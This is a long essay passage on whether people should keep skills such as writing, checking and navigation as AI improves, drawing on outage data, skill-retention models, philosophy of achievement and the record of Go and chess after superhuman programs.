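Having AI judge the work too is not yet a good solution for essays. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), three leading systems, including the April 2026 versions of Claude and ChatGPT, marked more than 750 student essays. They gave the same degree classification as human examiners only about half the time, and often misjudged the best and worst work. Human examiners also disagree with one another, and better models already exist, but for now universities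 still need people who can recognise a brilliant essay.

### Fewer mistakes left to catch

Checking becomes less valuable as AI makes fewer mistakes. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were about 26 percentage points more accurate than inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. If that gap stayed the same, their experience would rescue this many readings in every 1,000:

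| Share of AI suggestions that are wrong | Wrong suggestions | Extra correct readings from experience |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 77 |
| 5% | 50 | 13 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 |

The true decline could be steeper. If Bainbridge is right about attention, people will miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer, and the remaining errors will probably be harder to spot. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. But three readings in 1,000 is 3,000 in a million, and a national screening programme might well pay for that.

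People who check AI's work also do harm when they overrule correct answers. Suppose a doctor corrects half of an AI's mistakes but wrongly overrules 3% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the doctor raises accuracy to 87.6%. If it is right 95% of the time, the same doctor lowers accuracy to about 94.7%. In the GPT-4 trial, the AI may already have been accurate enough on written cases that doctors made its results worse by overruling it, since it did much better alone than they did with it.

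The need to check AI's work is a good reason to have a skill today, but a less reliable reason to spend ten years acquiring one. When Epoch AI's researchers tried to automate their own jobs, they found that ordinary office work still requires this checking.

### The person and the tool as one system

Andy Clark would question why a person has to be able to check AI's work alone. In their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he already believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up. If that is right, thinking well with AI counts as thinking well, and losing the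 ability to do it alone is no worse than Otto's reliance on his notebook.

Clark and Chalmers set conditions, though, and Otto meets them. He always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what it says. He also accepted the entries when he wrote them, although Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this last condition is necessary.

A chatbot can meet the first two conditions. The third conflicts with supervision, because a person who accepts AI's answers without question is doing what the misled radiologists did. If people have to check the answers, the chatbot is more like an adviser than a part of their memory. The chatbot fails the fourth condition more clearly, since most of what it tells people is new to them.

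Still, Clark's view is a fair objection to judging people only by tests without AI, though it doesn't make their own abilities irrelevant. The consultants with GPT-4 did better than their colleagues on 18 tasks and worse on the nineteenth, and the difference depended on knowing when to rely on the model.

### Knowing what one wants

Arguments for human skills that rely on AI's mistakes get weaker as AI improves. Andy Matuschak, who designs tools for learning, looks for reasons to learn that would still hold with better AI. In *What kinds of learning will be valuable*, he gives the example of asking GPT-4 to translate code from JavaScript to Python. He needed to know both languages because the model made mistakes. But the task had a right answer and the model had all the information it needed, so a better model would remove that need.

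Other tasks have no right answer until somebody decides what they want. Matuschak lists software design, urban planning, public policy and "composition of all kinds". Several things follow for the person in charge:

- They have to be able to communicate what they want, which takes vocabulary and some idea of what is possible.
- They often find out what they want by doing the work, so they cannot hand over a complete set of instructions at the start.
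- They need taste to tell which version is better.
- They may have only a vague feeling about what to try next, which they can act on but can't yet put into words.

For example, AI can write a moving eulogy, but only the dead man's daughter can decide which memories of him she wants people to hear, and she may not know until she has written a few bad drafts. This is a better argument for writing than Graham's because it requires only that people sometimes work out what they mean by trying to say it, not that all serious thinking happen on paper.

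It is less clear how much skill this takes. Most people who hire an architect can't draw plans but still get a house they like, because the architect asks questions and shows them sketches. AI can do the same, and can write twenty versions of the eulogy for the daughter to react to. Reacting is easier than composing, and for many purposes it will be enough. But she can choose only among the versions she sees, and may settle for a good one that leaves out what she would have wanted to say.

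Taste raises a similar problem. Mollick had to tell the model that its literature website was joyless. Matuschak asks, but doesn't answer, how much people need to make things themselves to develop that kind of judgment. If they can develop it by reading and comparing, schools could follow Villasenor and teach students mostly to judge writing. If they have to write badly for some years first, students will still need to practise writing, even if they later leave most of it to AI.

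## The value of keeping a skill in case it is needed

Someone who no longer needs a skill to check AI's work may still want it as a backup. The AI might break down, or a company or government might take it away. AI might also improve more slowly than expected, so that someone who decided not to learn a skill ends up needing it. The skill therefore has option value, meaning that it keeps a choice open. Like insurance, it can be worth having even if it goes unused in most years.

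### What a spare skill is worth

Suppose an accountant relies on AI to prepare a company's accounts. Practicing enough to still be able to prepare them by hand costs $1,000 a year. If the AI becomes unavailable for eight weeks and the accountant can't do the work, the company loses $5,000 a week, or $40,000 in all.

| Yearly chance of failure | Expected yearly loss without the skill | Worth $1,000 of upkeep? |
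|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $200 | No |
| 2% | $800 | No |
| 2.5% | $1,000 | Break-even |
| 5% | $2,000 | Yes |

A company that would go bankrupt from a $40,000 loss might sensibly pay to maintain the skill even at 2%, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fire on average.

The result changes if the accountant can relearn the skill quickly, as people usually can. If relearning takes two weeks, the failure costs $10,000 instead of $40,000. At a 5% chance of failure, the expected loss is then $500 a year, so upkeep is no longer worth $1,000. Someone who never learned the skill might need a year of training and would lose the full $40,000, because the failure would be long over by then.

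With a 5% chance of failure, never learning the skill costs $2,000 a year on average, keeping it in practice costs $1,000, and learning it once and letting it fade costs $500. The last option is the cheapest if the initial course costs less than about $25,700, which is the present value of saving $1,500 a year over never learning, for 40 years at a 5% discount rate. This is a reason to worry more about never-skilling than about deskilling, at least where a failure lasts long enough for people to relearn.

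### How often AI becomes unavailable

AI services fail often, but usually not for long. Wu's registry of outages from January 2025 to October 2026 (*AIDA*, 2026) lists 709 disruptions to developers' services at 17 AI companies that lasted between an hour and a day, averaging about 3.6 hours. OpenAI's disruptions add up to 887 hours and Anthropic's to 838, or roughly 5% of the period for each. Many disruptions affect only some requests, so the services were completely unavailable for less time than these totals.

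When an AI service fails, most people can wait a few hours or switch to another company's AI, but switching does not always work. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once. Some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours after a failure at a computing centre in Memphis, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and nobody has confirmed a common cause.

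Governments can also cut off access to AI. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order arrived after 5 p.m. and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day, so customers had almost no time to prepare. Fable 5 came back at the end of the month, but Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations approved by the government, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

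Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so for most customers the backup was a slightly worse AI. This makes the case for human backup much weaker, because a person needs the skill only when every adequate system is unavailable at once and the work cannot wait.

### What people do without it

Wu also studied people who write programs that trade automatically on Ethereum, a public blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to about 67% of its usual level, and over four days the total was about 15% below usual. Programs already running kept trading as normal. Some of these programmers may have been unable to write the code without AI, but others probably could have and preferred to wait.

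An earlier withdrawal, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, did less damage. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured its effect using data on 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), experienced developers were about as productive as before, apart from minor slowdowns on simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more and better code without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) adds that developers closed notably fewer issues, the bug reports and requests that a project receives. But ChatGPT was only a few months old, so nearly all of these people had learned to program without it. The results show how well people cope when they still have the skill, and a ban today would be a harder test.

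In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of AI in South Korea to go four working days without it. Some put tasks off until the study was over, gave up on them, or accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an email in imperfect English. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Oh and colleagues think most of these problems arose because people had reorganised their work around AI, not because they had lost skill. That seems fair for the email. The coding student is a clear case of never-skilling, although she also said she had little wish to learn.

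The study was small and its participants were mostly young, but it suggests that a lot of office work can wait four days. Backup skills matter most for urgent work, such as treating a patient or landing an aircraft. Speaking without AI is a skill people need every week, so its value hardly depends on the chance of an outage.

### When a firm should pay for practice

An employer who wants a human backup has to let people practise, and that usually means accepting worse work in the meantime. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model this decision over two periods. The main variables are:

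- skill, the share of tasks a worker gets right alone;
- capability, the share AI gets right when it is working;
- reliability, how often AI works at all, as opposed to failing and leaving the task to the worker;
- engagement, how much of the work the firm passes through the worker while AI is working.

The model concerns workers who are worse than the AI. Having them do the work lowers output now, but it slows their loss of skill or makes them more skilled, which helps if the AI fails later.

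Suppose a worker gets 60% of tasks right and the AI gets 90% right when it works. The table compares full engagement with no engagement per 1,000 tasks, using the rates of learning and forgetting from one of Singh and colleagues' illustrations. It leaves out discounting and the higher wage a more skilled worker can earn.

| How often the AI fails | Correct tasks lost now | Correct tasks gained in the next period |
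|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 2 |
| 10% | 14 | 9 |
| 20% | 12 | 19 |

Practice is worth paying for at 20%, provided the gain exceeds the increase in wages, but at 10% the firm would do better to let workers lose the skill.

These rates come from a hypothetical example, not workplace data, in which the AI fails 45% of the time at first and 35% later. Those figures would be absurd if failure meant only outages, but they are less so if it includes tasks that are too hard for the AI, since the best systems still fail more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The model also treats every failed task as equally serious. A hospital or an airline, where one failure can kill people, should pay for practice at much lower failure rates than those in the table.

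The model treats capability and reliability separately because they affect the value of a backup differently. If next year's AI gets 95% of tasks right instead of 90% but is down just as often, the worker's skill is worth as much as before, because it matters only when the AI is down. If the AI is down half as often, the skill is worth about half as much. Better reliability also makes the skill harder to keep, because the worker gets less practice doing the job alone. Bainbridge made essentially the same point. With the table's rates, the skill holds steady at 86% engagement when the AI is down 10% of the time, but needs 98% when it is down 1% of the time.

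A firm whose workers cannot leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to gain from it. When workers can move between two firms that pay the same wages, the firms also compete by offering jobs in which people learn. Practice can then shift to the most skilled workers still below the AI's level, because giving them practice reduces output less and the labour market pays more for each improvement in their skill.

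Becker's problem still arises, though, when workers don't care much about what a job will teach them. Firms then provide less practice than they would for workers who had to stay. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, one firm trains its workers fully, while an identical rival trains nobody, later draws on the same pool of workers, and earns about 4% more per worker.

### The Navy and the stars

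The US Navy gave up celestial navigation, a backup skill, and later decided to bring it back. Celestial navigation means working out a ship's position from the sun, moon, stars and planets, using a sextant. GPS is far more accurate. It can place a ship within yards, while even a skilled celestial navigator may be several miles off, according to HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*. The Navy also had a complicated new electronic navigation system to teach, and Rear Admiral Michael White, who ran the Navy's training, told Michigan Public (2016) that the Navy did not have infinite time.

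The Navy ended fleet-wide training in celestial navigation in 2006. It restored the subject for ships' navigators in 2011 and for students at the Naval Academy in 2015. Ryan Rogers, who taught navigation there, told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that the problem with relying on computers was that "there's no backup". Press reports stressed the danger of cyberattacks, but in the academy's own account, *Charting a New Course*, Arneson (2015) considered them less likely to disable a ship's navigation than ordinary faults such as electrical failures or broken satellites.

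The Navy restored the skill more fully for some people than for others. Ocean Navigator reports that academy students got three hours of theory and did not learn to use a sextant. Commissioned officers at the Surface Warfare School got 26 hours, including sextant practice. This division is sensible for a backup skill because a ship needs only one or two people who can find its position. Three hours of theory probably would not enable anyone to navigate a ship home, but it might make the full course easier to learn later.

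A backup also doesn't have to be as good as what it replaces. A navigation error of several miles matters little in the middle of the Atlantic. People who have to write without AI for a month only need to write instructions that a colleague can follow, which takes much less skill than writing as well as AI does.

### Nobody knows when AI will arrive

A skill also has option value because AI may take longer to replace it than people expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey on when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. To count, AI had to do this on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100.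 Assuming it does happen by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047.

Multiplying those figures by 80% gives a rough forecast for someone who is 18 in 2026:

| Year | Student's age | Chance that AI has reached this level |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 31 | 20% |
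| 2050 | 42 | 40% |
| 2065 | 57 | 60% |

A student who plans as if AI were certain to overtake them in 2050 will probably be wrong by a decade or more. On these figures, there is a one in five chance that it happens at the start of their career, and a two in five chance that it still hasn't happened when they are nearly 60.

Even this range is too narrow, because it leaves out most of the disagreement between experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take several decades. They disagree partly about how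 much AI's benchmark scores show about its ability to do other things, so higher scores alone may not bring their forecasts closer.

Forecasters also revise their AGI dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individuals with good records. In 2025 they mostly moved their dates later, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The AI Futures group moved its dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

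There is some reason to think the expert panel underestimates how fast AI will progress. In 2025 its median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* The survey's definition also covers nearly all office work, and AI can replace a single skill much sooner, as it largely has for everyday writing.

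Uncertainty favours learning in stages. It does not always favour learning more, because time spent on one skill is time taken from another. Suppose a $20,000 course is worth $80,000 if AI progresses slowly and nothing if it progresses quickly, and the two are equally likely. A student who has to commit to the whole course gains $20,000 on average. If they can instead pay $5,000 for the first part and find out how fast AI is moving before paying the rest, they gain $60,000 if AI is slow and lose $5,000 if it is fast, for an average gain of $27,500. The extra $7,500 is the option value of being able to stop.

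Real news about AI is rarely so clear, as the forecasters' changes of direction show. Some skills are also harder to learn later in life. An adult can take a bookkeeping course at 40, but someone who never learned to write and reason well as a child would have trouble catching up while holding a job.

### When everyone loses the skill

A strong argument against asking everyone to keep every skill is that someone who loses a skill can hire someone who has kept it. Suppose 1,000 companies each face the accountant's 5% yearly chance of an eight-week failure. If the failures happen independently, about eight companies will need help at any one time. A shared pool of 20 specialists would nearly always be enough. Keeping them in practice would cost $20,000 a year, compared with $1 million to keep an accountant in practice at every company.

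But if all 1,000 companies use the same AI, they may all lose it in the same week, and the 20 specialists could help only 2% of them. The number of specialists a society needs therefore depends on how often AI systems fail together. Wu found that 27% of the disruptions for which companies gave a cause traced back to a problem at a cloud provider, which several AI companies may share. But companies rarely gave a cause, so the true share could be different.

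A society also can't relearn a skill as easily as a person can. Rogers told reporters that the Navy had gone about ten years without teaching celestial navigation. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* describes officials still rebuilding the programme for enlisted sailors in 2015, four years after officers' training resumed. The Navy still had textbooks and people who had learned the skill before 2006. After another thirty years, most of those people would have retired, and the Navy would have lost what they knew that wasn't in the textbooks. AI could probably teach a lost skill very well, but not if people need the skill because AI is no longer available.

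Each company can hope that others will keep some specialists, as the rival firm does in Singh and colleagues' example. The Navy avoided this problem by requiring its officers to learn celestial navigation, and licensing bodies could likewise require a few doctors, engineers or accountants in each region to maintain their skills. As AI becomes more reliable, they could require this of fewer people, but they should be slow to let the number reach zero because the last few experts are also the only people who can teach those skills.

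This argument gives most people grounds to learn to read, write and reason well, because people use those abilities to learn almost everything else. It does not require them to keep specialised skills. An adult who can read, write and reason well could work through an old accounting textbook in a crisis, while someone who had always left those abilities to AI would have to develop them first.

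## The value of a skill for its own sake, and the record of chess and Go

Two practical reasons to have a skill are to check AI's work and to fill in for it during an outage. Both reasons weaken as AI becomes more accurate and reliable. A skill valued for its own sake may not lose value in the same way. Matuschak lists dancing, playing the cello and solving crosswords as activities that people enjoy because they do them themselves. People enjoy solving a crossword even though its setter already knows the answers, so a machine that solves it too does not spoil the pleasure.

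Several philosophers have tried to explain what makes such activities good, and their explanations differ on how much people lose when a machine can do them better.

### Suits on choosing the harder way

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defends the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golf illustrates the full definition:

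1. The player has a goal that anyone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole.
2. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it. A golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in.
3. The player accepts the rules willingly, because without them there would be no game.

Outside games, as The Marginalian (2026) quotes Suits, people regard adding needless obstacles as "a decidedly irrational thing to do".

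On this account, a better machine does not harm a game, because the rules can forbid using it as a shortcut, just as mountaineers decline to take a helicopter. Suits thinks games would be people's main pursuit in a world where machines provided everything. One character in his utopia builds houses by carpentry instead of ordering them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Hurka (2019) describes life there as mainly the pursuit of ends by needlessly difficult means.

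Writing could become a game in this sense. Someone who could have AI write their letters to a friend but writes them unaided for the challenge has chosen the harder way. But the player has to accept the rules willingly. A farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, and neither is a pupil who writes an essay without AI only because the school forbids it.

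Suits also claims that playing games is the highest good, which is much harder to accept. On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the philosopher John Danaher notes that in Suits's utopia nothing of value depends on who wins, and he discusses Christopher Yorke's paper arguing that the utopia is unintelligible. But a person can reject the utopia and still think a mountain is worth climbing when a helicopter could take them to the top.

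### Hurka and Bradford on difficulty

Suits's definition does not explain why overcoming an unnecessary obstacle would be good. In *Games and the Good* (2006), a two-part paper with John Tasioulas, Thomas Hurka argues that difficult activities are good in themselves. One reason is that people call something an achievement only if it is hard. Building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale, and tying a shoelace is usually no achievement at all.

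Hurka's other reason comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that stimulates the brain to give someone the pleasure of any activity they like. A person on the machine might lie in a tank believing they were curing cancer. Hurka thinks that if that life lacks something, it lacks knowledge of the world and real success in changing it.

He offers a deliberately artificial way to measure an achievement. Each goal a person achieves counts for one unit, plus one more for every goal they achieved as a means to it. Suppose a researcher writes a report in two parts, each of which needs two pieces of analysis:

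| What the researcher achieves | Units each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pieces of analysis | 1 | 4 |
| 2 parts of the report | 3 | 6 |
| 1 finished report | 7 | 7 |

The total is 17, while seven unrelated tasks would total 7. If the researcher asks AI for the finished report, the total is about 1. Using AI this way therefore removes most of the value, but a researcher who writes the report alone loses none of it just because AI could have written it.

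Hurka makes an exception for useful work. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of someone who spends their life trying to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of their efforts, Hurka thinks their life's work was better in itself, as well as more useful. In a world where pushing a button produced food and cured diseases, people could still go through the steps of farming or medicine, but they would no longer be feeding or curing anyone who needed their help. Better AI would therefore take away part of the value of a doctor's diagnosis, but almost none of the value of a chess victory, which never had a useful result.

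In *Featured Philosop-her*, Gwen Bradford (2016) summarises a similar theory from her book *Achievement*. She defines an achievement as a difficult process that someone carries out competently and that ends in a product, even a worthless one. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm. By the same reasoning, a task that is easy for AI can still be an achievement for a person. She thinks achievements are good because they exercise the will and the ability to reason, which are central to being human.

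One objection is that this would make washing clothes on a washboard a valuable achievement. Bradford accepts that it would, and points out that plenty of people bake bread or brew beer when they could easily buy better. People still have little reason to take up the washboard, because they could put the effort into something more valuable.

This is a sensible reply, but it weakens the case for any particular skill, because a person who gives up writing for carpentry has swapped one achievement for another. Bradford also says that learning to drive is an achievement but everyday driving is not. Likewise, someone who has written a thousand meeting summaries loses very little by leaving the next one to AI, while a student who has never written a proper essay may lose a lot.

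In the other half of the paper, Tasioulas argues that the main good in playing games is play, not achievement. If so, the strength of the best machine matters even less, because a bad player who enjoys the game may be getting most of what it offers.

### MacIntyre's chess-playing child

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who would rather have candy. The child gets 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and the same again for winning. As long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat. MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually come to value what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, and would then lose out by cheating.

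MacIntyre calls candy, money and fame external goods, because people can always get them in some other way. Goods internal to chess are available only by playing chess or a game very like it. An unbeatable program cannot take the internal goods away from anyone, but it can take away the external ones if people stop paying for what humans do. It also makes cheating easier for anyone who plays only for the external goods.

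The University of Edinburgh blog post *Missing the point?* (2026) argues that students who use generative AI uncritically may still get the degree, but they miss the disciplined inquiry and the development of judgment that were the point of the course. The post concedes that many students go to university mainly to get a job, and that universities didn't create this problem.

On MacIntyre's view, a better machine could still do serious harm, because the child in his example began playing chess for candy. Most people learn to write because schools and employers reward it, and some of them come to love it. If the rewards disappear, adults who already love writing lose nothing that matters to them, but fewer children will get far enough to find out whether they love it.

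MacIntyre adds that people who have never taken part in a practice cannot judge its internal goods. This seems broadly right, as nobody learns what is good about chess by reading the rules. But it makes the claim difficult to test, because the people qualified to say whether ten years of practice were worthwhile have spent ten years on it, and few of them will want to conclude that the time was wasted.

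### When nobody needs the result

Many people worry that effort feels hollow once nobody needs what it produces. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines the extreme case, a future in which AI development has gone well and human effort has no practical purpose.

Nick Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy, as Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of his book. In shallow redundancy, people lose their jobs but can still find purpose in hobbies, art, sport and conversation. In deep redundancy, even self-improvement needs no effort. Tiny robots could condition people's bodies during sleep, and brain editing could give them new skills without study. Wanting to become a better pianist would no longer be a reason to practise. Hurka or Bradford could reply that acquiring a skill this way is no achievement, though the pianist might still achieve something by using it to play a very hard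 piece.

Bostrom is still fairly optimistic. He thinks pleasure and beauty could make up for some loss of meaning, and that AI could design absorbing challenges for people, which he calls artificial purpose. He grants that on one leading theory, by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, lives in such a world would lack an ingredient of meaning because people could no longer produce anything of value. But he argues that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton reasonably objects that Bostrom never works out how to weigh these goods against each other.

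Whether a challenge feels hollow probably depends on why people took it up. A woman who carries water to her village has good reason to stop when the pipes arrive, and would feel foolish if she carried on. A mountaineer still has reason to climb when there is an easier way up, because he never needed to be at the top. People do most writing at work because they need the result, but they keep a diary more for the sake of writing it.

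Deep redundancy is also still far from ordinary life in 2026. A medical student can expect to help patients who would otherwise be worse off, and most paid projects still need a person. But something like Bostrom's problem already exists for routine emails and summaries, and few people seem to mind.

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, would not be surprised by that. Danaher argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its automation. He is much more worried about automation in the rest of life, where he thinks technology can block achievement, make the world harder to understand, capture people's attention, manipulate them, and turn them into passive recipients of well-being. When he writes that human obsolescence is imminent, he means that people's activities will matter less, as he told Mason, in *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*

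He considers two remedies, that people merge with machines to stay relevant or that they devote themselves to virtual worlds. He finds merging risky and less attractive than it first appears. He prefers the virtual worlds, and insists that what people do there can be as real as much of what they do now.

Some work does provide achievement, and Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, examine what happens to it when work is automated. They judge an achievement by the value of what it produces, how much the person contributed, how much effort it took and how freely the person did it. By these measures, an engineer who designs a car for robots to build has achieved more than a worker who assembles a car that an algorithm designed. Similarly, someone who works out a report's argument and lets AI draft it would achieve more than someone who fills in an outline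 that AI supplied.

In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter objects that this argument conflates the claim that some achievements will disappear from work with the claim that work will offer fewer achievements overall. The first claim is easy to believe, but the second is less certain, because a programmer who no longer writes code by hand might now be able to build something that used to take a whole team.

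### Losing an activity and losing a capacity

Shannon Vallor (2014) argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* that technology can cause people to lose the moral skills they need to develop practical wisdom and good character. Her examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. Similarly, someone who lets AI answer every awkward message from a friend gets less practice at working out what the friend needs to hear. Vallor thinks technology could also improve moral skills, but that market and cultural forces are not currently pushing it that way.

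In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), Vallor warns that machine expertise, or something that merely looks like it, will often seem a cheaper and more attractive substitute for human wisdom. Past automation eventually opened up new and richer kinds of work for people, but Vallor thinks this may not happen again.

In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, Avigail Ferdman (2025) distinguishes losing a skill in some activity from losing a basic human capacity. Ferdman lists writing, basket-weaving, coding and navigating as skills in particular domains, and accepts that losing such skills is sometimes harmless and can free people to learn others. But Ferdman holds that losing the capacities to reason, create, care for other people and persist at something difficult is always bad, however good the machines become, because these capacities are part of living well.

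The argument depends on which activities maintain which capacities, and there is little evidence about that. Ferdman writes that evidence of erosion is growing and cites the Polish colonoscopy study and Gerlich's survey, but neither shows a lasting loss. The experiment in which people gave up on fraction problems is more relevant because it concerned persistence, but it lasted only minutes.

Ferdman mainly argues that individuals should not have to resist deskilling by willpower alone. People develop a capacity slowly, usually with help from someone who already has it, and they learn to value it in the process. If few people around them value careful reasoning, they have little reason to get good at it. This is plausible, and it resembles MacIntyre's account of the child, who also needs a teacher. So AI could make these capacities much harder to acquire without making them less valuable.

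### Letters, speeches and apologies

Some things matter to other people partly because of who made them. If a man misses his sister's wedding and writes to apologise, she wants to know that he has thought about what he did. AI could write a more graceful apology, but if he sends it without changing a word, she learns almost nothing about him.

Better AI does not weaken this relational argument, but it makes sincerity harder to show. A long, careful letter used to be fairly good evidence that someone had spent an evening on it. Now AI might have written it in ten seconds, and a reader who suspects this may discount even a letter that took all evening. Readers in Mehrotra's report often rated AI stories higher until they learned who had written them, which suggests they too cared about more than the words on the page.

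But making something oneself need not take much skill. A clumsy apology can be more convincing than a polished one, and grandparents put a child's drawing on the fridge even if it is badly drawn. The argument gives people a reason to write their own apologies, but only a weak reason to spend years learning to write them well. Speeches need more skill, because a best man who mumbles will bore the guests however much he loves the groom.

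People also accept a lot of help. Voters know that politicians have speechwriters and mostly don't mind, as long as the politician means what they say and can answer questions about it. Someone who uses AI to write to their in-laws in a second language may be showing more care than if they had sent three safe sentences of their own.

The relational argument therefore applies to a small share of what people write, but one they care about a great deal. It hardly applies to a product description, whose readers have no relationship with the writer. It applies to more of what people say aloud, since a listener is usually there to hear from that particular speaker.

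### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess and Go offer a partial test of these ideas, because machines have been better than every human at both for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at Go, four games to one in March 2016.

People kept playing chess after computers became unbeatable. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022 and had more than 200 million by 2025. Those figures count accounts, many of which are probably dormant, so the number of regular players is much smaller. The growth also owes a lot to the internet, the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. It is good evidence that interest in a game can survive an unbeatable machine, but not that the machine increased it. The record for Go is harder to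 interpret because the game had been losing players in Japan for decades before AlphaGo.

Professional Go also continued. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, collected 30,995 official matches between 357 Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, including the four years after AlphaGo's victory. Players used to train by going over top players' games and discussing them with one another, but many now study with an AI program instead.

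### Go professionals got better

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to simulate 10,000 ways the game might go. They scored the move by comparing its chance of winning with that of the move KataGo would have chosen.

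The quality of human play in Go had been fairly flat for 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players may not consult a program during a match, so the rise reflects their unaided play.

Players also became more adventurous. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before in their records. After 2016 this move tended to come earlier. It also became a much better move, as their index of decision quality shows when measured against ordinary moves before superhuman AI:

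| Kind of move | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| The first new move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Leaving the known path used to cost players 0.61 points on the index, and now costs them only about 0.10.

Perhaps the professionals had simply memorised AI's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of all the moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% got better too.
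- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence new to the records, so players could hardly have memorised what to do next. Their moves still improved between moves 21 and 50.
- Players also improved on the moves they made just after an opponent had departed from AI's preferred line.

Memorisation may explain some of the improvement, but not all of it. The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw a superhuman program, so something else could have contributed. Still, a sudden rise after 66 flat years is unlikely to be a coincidence. The analysis covers only the first 60 moves of each game, while the Korean matches averaged 216, so it does not show whether play improved as much in the endgame.

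The Korean data suggest that access to AI's analysis helped professionals more than seeing its moves alone. On average, a professional's move lowered the chance of winning by about 3.5 percentage points compared with AI's choice. This gap did not shrink meaningfully after AlphaGo's victory, when players could see only its moves. It shrank after October 2017, when free programs such as Leela Zero let them see how AI rated each position and how it would respond to other moves.

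Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn more from AI's reasoning than from its actions. This fits the experiments in which people who asked AI for explanations did better than those who asked for answers. But the free programs also gave every professional a superhuman opponent at home, and practice against it may have helped as much as the explanations. Some players may also have cheated, and there were reports of professionals using AI in online matches during the pandemic. However, the Korean data end in March 2020, so later online cheating cannot explain the improvement in those data.

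### Why Lee Sedol retired

Lee Sedol retired on 27 November 2019, more than three and a half years after losing to AlphaGo. Danaher and Nyholm, citing the BBC, report that he saw no point in continuing because he could no longer compete with machines. He said that even if he became the number one player, he would not be at the top.

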